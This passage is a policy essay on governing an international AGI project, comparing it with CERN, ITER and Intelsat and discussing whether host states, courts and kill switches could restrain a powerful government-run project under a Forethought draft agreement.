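CERN and ITER depend on their hosts in a way that an AGI project might not. France could cut off ITER's electricity, for example, and neither laboratory could resist that kind of pressure. Their immunity protects a weak organisation from a strong state. An AGI project might also start out weak, as a group of data centres that need a host's land and power. But if it succeeded, it could have better cyberweapons, intelligence and military technology than its host, which might then need protection from the project.

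*Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can seize a company that becomes too powerful, or threaten to. This check does not work on a project that governments run themselves. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but this is less likely to work against a coalition, which has more military power than a single state and may control the whole supply chain. A coalition is safer in one respect, because its members can restrain each other, but fewer outsiders can restrain it.

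This affects the legal safeguards too, because a regulator's order to suspend work depends on a state that can enforce it, and a tribunal's award depends on a project that is willing to pay. Physical controls such as kill switches may last longer, but it still matters who can decide to use them. Forethought's draft does not specify whether each founding member could use the switches alone. If each could, any of nine governments could shut the project down to get its way. If they all had to agree, the United States could keep the project running even if every other founding member wanted to stop it.

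Any courts and regulators would need to be in place while the project still depended on its hosts. Forethought's draft allows the members to postpone their permanent agreement until five years after they develop AGI, or until 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members also began with a temporary agreement, and in 1973 the United States accepted a limit of 40% of the votes. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If the AGI project's lead were growing, its strongest members would have little reason to accept new limits on their power.
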